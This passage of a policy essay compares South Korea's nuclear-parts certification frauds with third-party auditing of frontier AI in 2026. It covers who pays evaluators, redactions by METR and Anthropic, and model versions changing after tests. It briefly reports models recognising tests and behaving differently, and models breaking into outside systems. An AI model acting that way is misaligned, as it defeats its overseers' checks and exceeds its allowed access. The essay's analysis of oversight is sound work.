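The most serious recurrence so far involved 718 counterfeit bearings at four of the country's five nuclear plants, a quarter of the bearings in KHNP's highest safety grade. The lawmaker Cho Incheol published KHNP audit data on them in October 2025, as reported in Asia Economy's *One in Four KHNP Nuclear Plant Bearings Found to Be Counterfeit*. KHNP had checked little more than dimensions and materials on delivery, and it discovered the fakes only when staff investigated why equipment was running at abnormal temperatures.

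A bad bearing is noticeable because it runs hot, whereas the cable had shown no sign of trouble. If a quarter of the most important bearings could get past KHNP's checks more than a decade after the scandal, it is hard to be confident about parts whose defects do not show in everyday use.

KINS considers the measures effective, although Weoltae Kim told the 2018 workshop that their effectiveness was difficult to evaluate. Kim's assessment is easier to defend, because a fall in detected forgeries could reflect less forgery or less inspection, and the first fraud went undetected for about nine years. KINS could learn more by regularly tracing a random sample of certificates to their sources and publishing the share found to be false. The recheck provides a baseline of just under 1 percent.

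Foreign customers provide one check that does not depend on Korean institutions. Faulty parts reached the reactors South Korea built in the Emirates, and a Canadian adviser to that project told *MIT Technology Review* that the Emiratis "lost complete faith in the Korean supply chain." In November 2026 the Czech nuclear regulator made its first on-site check of Korean quality management for the planned reactors at Dukovany, according to *체코 원전 규제기관, 한국의 두코바니 품질관리 현장 첫 점검…"계약 이후 최초"* (송, 2026). Such inspections mainly protect the export projects, but Korean plants that share suppliers with them may also benefit.

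Andrews-Speed argues that the main domestic obstacle is the regulator's weakness. After 2013 the government lowered the NSSC chair's rank from minister to vice-minister and made the chair answer to the prime minister instead of the president. The NSSC needs other ministries' approval to issue regulations, which delays some and stops others. Its chair serves a three-year term and the president a five-year term, so one president can shape the whole commission. Andrews-Speed also mentions an allegation that the NSSC tones down KINS's safety reports. KHNP and KEPCO E&C are still monopolies under strong government influence.

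The record since then is mixed. In June 2021 the prime minister said he would ask the NSSC's chair to approve the Shin Hanul 1 reactor, and workers began loading fuel the next month. A regulator with more standing would not have to face such requests in public. But KHNP had hoped to load that fuel in 2019, and the NSSC's safety checks were part of the reason it could not. When KHNP kept the Hanbit 1 reactor running for almost 12 hours after it should have shut it down in May 2019, the NSSC suspended the reactor and sent in investigators with police powers.

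Openness has improved less. In August 2026 residents near the Hanul plant learned that borated water had leaked while workers were moving spent fuel between reactors. KHNP and the NSSC had not told them for more than ten days, according to *한울원전서 핵연료 붕산수 누설 '충격'....군감시기구·특위 등 진상규명 공동대응* (남, 2026). In 2012 the manager of Kori 1 had hidden a blackout from the regulator, but this time the regulator also failed to inform residents.

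Responsibility for nuclear policy has also moved. By October 2025 a new Ministry of Climate, Energy and Environment was handling plans for new reactors, according to Asia Economy's *[2025 Audit] Kim Sung-hwan* (2025). If the ministry also took over supervising KHNP, it inherited the conflict of interest.

Parliament questioned KHNP and the NSSC in October 2026. As 정 reports, lawmaker Choi Hyuk-jin accused KHNP of awarding a community support project without competitive bidding, giving parliament a false report about it and shielding the staff responsible. KHNP's audit department had not done even a routine check of the award. Choi said KHNP had handled 388.7 billion won of such projects in the same way over ten years. This is one lawmaker's accusation and does not involve reactor parts, but it concerns the kind of internal audit the 2014 Act relies on.

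At the same hearing another lawmaker, Hwang Jung-a, pressed the NSSC about four reactors that sat idle while it decided whether they could run beyond their original licences. Hwang put the cost at about 5.1 billion won a day. The NSSC's chair, Choi Won-ho, promised to check safety thoroughly and avoid unnecessary delay.

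## What carries over to the auditing of AI systems in 2026

Outside testing of AI systems is still mostly voluntary. Most of it relies on public information and on products that anyone can use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes stricter audits of the most capable models. When a developer shows outsiders confidential material, the two sides usually sign a private contract. The public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can influence when the test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish.

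In the United States, the main recent step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) According to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is supposed to monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

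In December the six companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

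The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to have qualified outsiders evaluate those models. It exempts models similar to one already shown to be safe, and developers that searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has issued a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations.

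On paper, South Korea's system was stronger than the American accord, because KHNP's contract made certification a condition of the sale and the NSSC could shut down a reactor.

### Who chooses and pays the examiner

JS Cable chose its own testing laboratory and presumably paid it. Anthropic will likewise pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the AI company, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better.

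The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent separate technical teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

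Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent, so the auditors had missed almost nine in ten violators. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the new payment system achieved alone. Expecting a recheck, for example, also gives auditors a reason to be honest, whoever pays them.

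Changing who paid the laboratory would probably not have made the Korean cable test reliable. If KHNP had hired Saehan TEP directly, the laboratory would have answered to a customer that, according to Andrews-Speed, also wanted the cables to pass. In Gujarat, by contrast, the reports went to a pollution regulator that had agreed to the experiment and presumably wanted accurate numbers.

An AI developer makes the model, runs it and earns money from it, so it combines the interests of JS Cable and KHNP. Pooled funding would help only if someone other than the developers chose the evaluators. A government that wants the product is not ideal for that role either. South Korea's energy ministry was responsible for getting reactors built. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres on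 the day of the accord, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

Evaluators can also depend on a developer without taking its money. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent the late summer and autumn of 2026 assessing how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR can't do this kind of work unless Anthropic gives it access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw that access whenever it likes. Unlike the Korean firms, METR has disclosed its ties to the industry, and Gyges quotes its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to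 employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them.

Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They would impose waiting periods on people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, whereas South Korea's post-retirement ban covers only people leaving the state companies.

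### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Two of the three cable samples that passed had not been exposed to radiation, so they did not match the aged cable they were meant to represent. With AI, the mismatch often arises after the test, when the developer retrains the model, changes its standing instructions or connects it to new tools. The old result then describes an earlier version of the system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

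The delay between the date a review covers and its publication can be long, even when the evaluator has good access. On 5 November METR published a review that covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier.

A test can also cover too little of the product. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents about auditing how AI systems fit with other components and with their surroundings. They cite an earlier count in which more than 57 percent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 percent targeted the full system. One study in their review claimed to audit systems for diagnosing skin cancer but measured only the models' performance, so it could not have found a fault in how clinics used the results.

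The comparison is unfair to developers in one respect. Skipping the radiation broke the rules of the cable test, whereas updates are a normal part of running software, and many make it safer. Developers can also prove fairly easily which model an evaluator tested by using a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. An outside checker could use the hash to confirm that the model in service matches the tested one, although it would have to cover the surrounding filters and instructions too. Unlike cables, models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, so even an exact match doesn't guarantee that the model will behave in service as it did in the test.

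### Who controls the report

The Canadian laboratory lost control of its findings once it sent them to Saehan TEP. METR publishes its own reports, so its client can't secretly redraw a graph, but the client may still be able to remove evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

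METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Outsiders can do little to narrow that range without the missing evidence.

Redaction is still far better than what happened in Korea, where readers of Saehan TEP's version of the cable report had no sign that anything was missing. METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence, list what it could and could not discuss, and publish its main conclusions freely. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR's newer agreement with Anthropic is stricter on the company. Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in preset categories, such as customer data and model architectures.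 METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

Under the accord, the outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. South Korea's reform has a similar weakness, because laboratories now send their reports directly to KHNP. Independent directors may well be more willing than a purchasing department to act on bad findings, but the accord gives no government agency a right to see what the directors receive. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the board, the executives and, in some cases, regulators.

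The Korean investigators exposed false documents by comparing them with the originals. An evaluator testing an AI system should therefore keep the original records, which are the questions put to the model, its complete answers and the logs behind each score. Some of these records are more dangerous than those in the Korean case. A thief gains little from a cable's insulation readings, but might gain a lot from a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. This risk is a good reason to restrict who may read the records, but not to leave the only copy with the company under examination.

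### Skill, time and access

Saehan TEP accepted a job it lacked the equipment to do. AI developers could easily hire a firm with a similar problem, since they set the year-end deadline for hiring auditors only four weeks in advance. In January, Brundage and colleagues had already named the supply of good auditors as one of the most urgent problems. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

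METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Gyges considers METR too small for the job. Under the newer agreement, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors inside large banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can send the evaluators away.

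Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a single system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. Level 2, which gives auditors more access to confidential information, is their near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. On this scale, no AI audit today could rule out a fraud like the Korean one, in which the maker of the product helped to falsify the evidence.

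When one auditor lacks the expertise, the same proposal recommends using subcontractors or a consortium. The Korean case suggests that in these arrangements the specialist who performs the test should deliver the results in person to the final reader, because otherwise the firm in the middle can rewrite them.

The Korean scandal is weak evidence for spending more on auditors' skills, however, because KEPCO E&C's engineers had the skill to catch the fraud but also had reasons to stay quiet. The argument for training AI evaluators better has to be based on how hard AI systems are to test.

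### Who checks the examiners

Some auditors want the White House to regulate AI auditors. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers' firms might profit from such rules, but the argument is sound. If a thorough audit takes three months and a superficial one takes two weeks, a company that only needs to have an auditor will find the superficial audit cheaper.

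Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American nonprofit that inspects the firms auditing listed companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards. Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, so they also have a stake in this market.

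The research literature is vague about who should audit AI systems. Of the documents that Davis and colleagues studied, 44.8 percent use the word "auditor", and most of those do not specify the auditor's position or qualifications. In 46.6 percent of the documents, developers of the audited system take part in the audit. These figures do not show how many audits lack an outside auditor. They are also weak evidence of company practice in 2026, since the researchers searched for documents in November 2024 and almost two-thirds of those they kept propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one.

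An additional supervisor could also fail, as South Korea's state testing facilities did. It adds protection if it gathers its own evidence, as the technical teams in Gujarat did. For AI, it could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model. It would also need penalties large enough to deter careless audits. An evaluator loses little from a careless audit if its contract limits its liability to its fee, much as the Korean supply contracts limited damages to the purchase price.

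AI auditing may also depend on informants, as both Korean cases did. In 2025 California passed a law that bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report serious dangers. But the person who knows that a report is false may work for the evaluator, as someone at Saehan TEP did. Evaluators' staff need protection too, and confidentiality clauses should not stop them from going to a regulator. AI whistleblowers may find it harder to prove their case where a test has no pass mark.

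### Tests without a pass mark

The cable test had a fixed pass mark, so anyone with both versions of the report could see the forgery, but many AI tests have no such mark. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Cotra supports outside evaluation but worries that the talk of "auditing" is premature.

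Two well-informed parties can disagree about whether an AI model has crossed a risk threshold without either of them falsifying anything. METR and Anthropic have already done so over a threshold that Anthropic set itself as an early warning of the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's risk report and much other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

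A developer under commercial pressure therefore has less need to forge a result. It can choose a test its model is likely to pass, or interpret a vague threshold generously. Neither is a crime, so prison terms for forgery like South Korea's would not deter either practice. Comparing reports with the originals would not help either, because an honest report of a weak test matches its original.

The difference is one of degree. Cable qualification also involves judgement, for instance about how long to age the samples. And some claims about AI are matters of fact, such as whether the company tested a model before release or the model could reach the internet during the test. The accord's signatories promised to ensure that their models do not break into outside systems, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models did. An auditor can compare the logs of such incidents with the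 company's account.

For the rest, someone has to set the passing thresholds first. The companies write their own minimum standards for internal controls, and under the accord's timetable they hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. An auditor who wants to be able to report a failure should get the thresholds in writing before testing begins.
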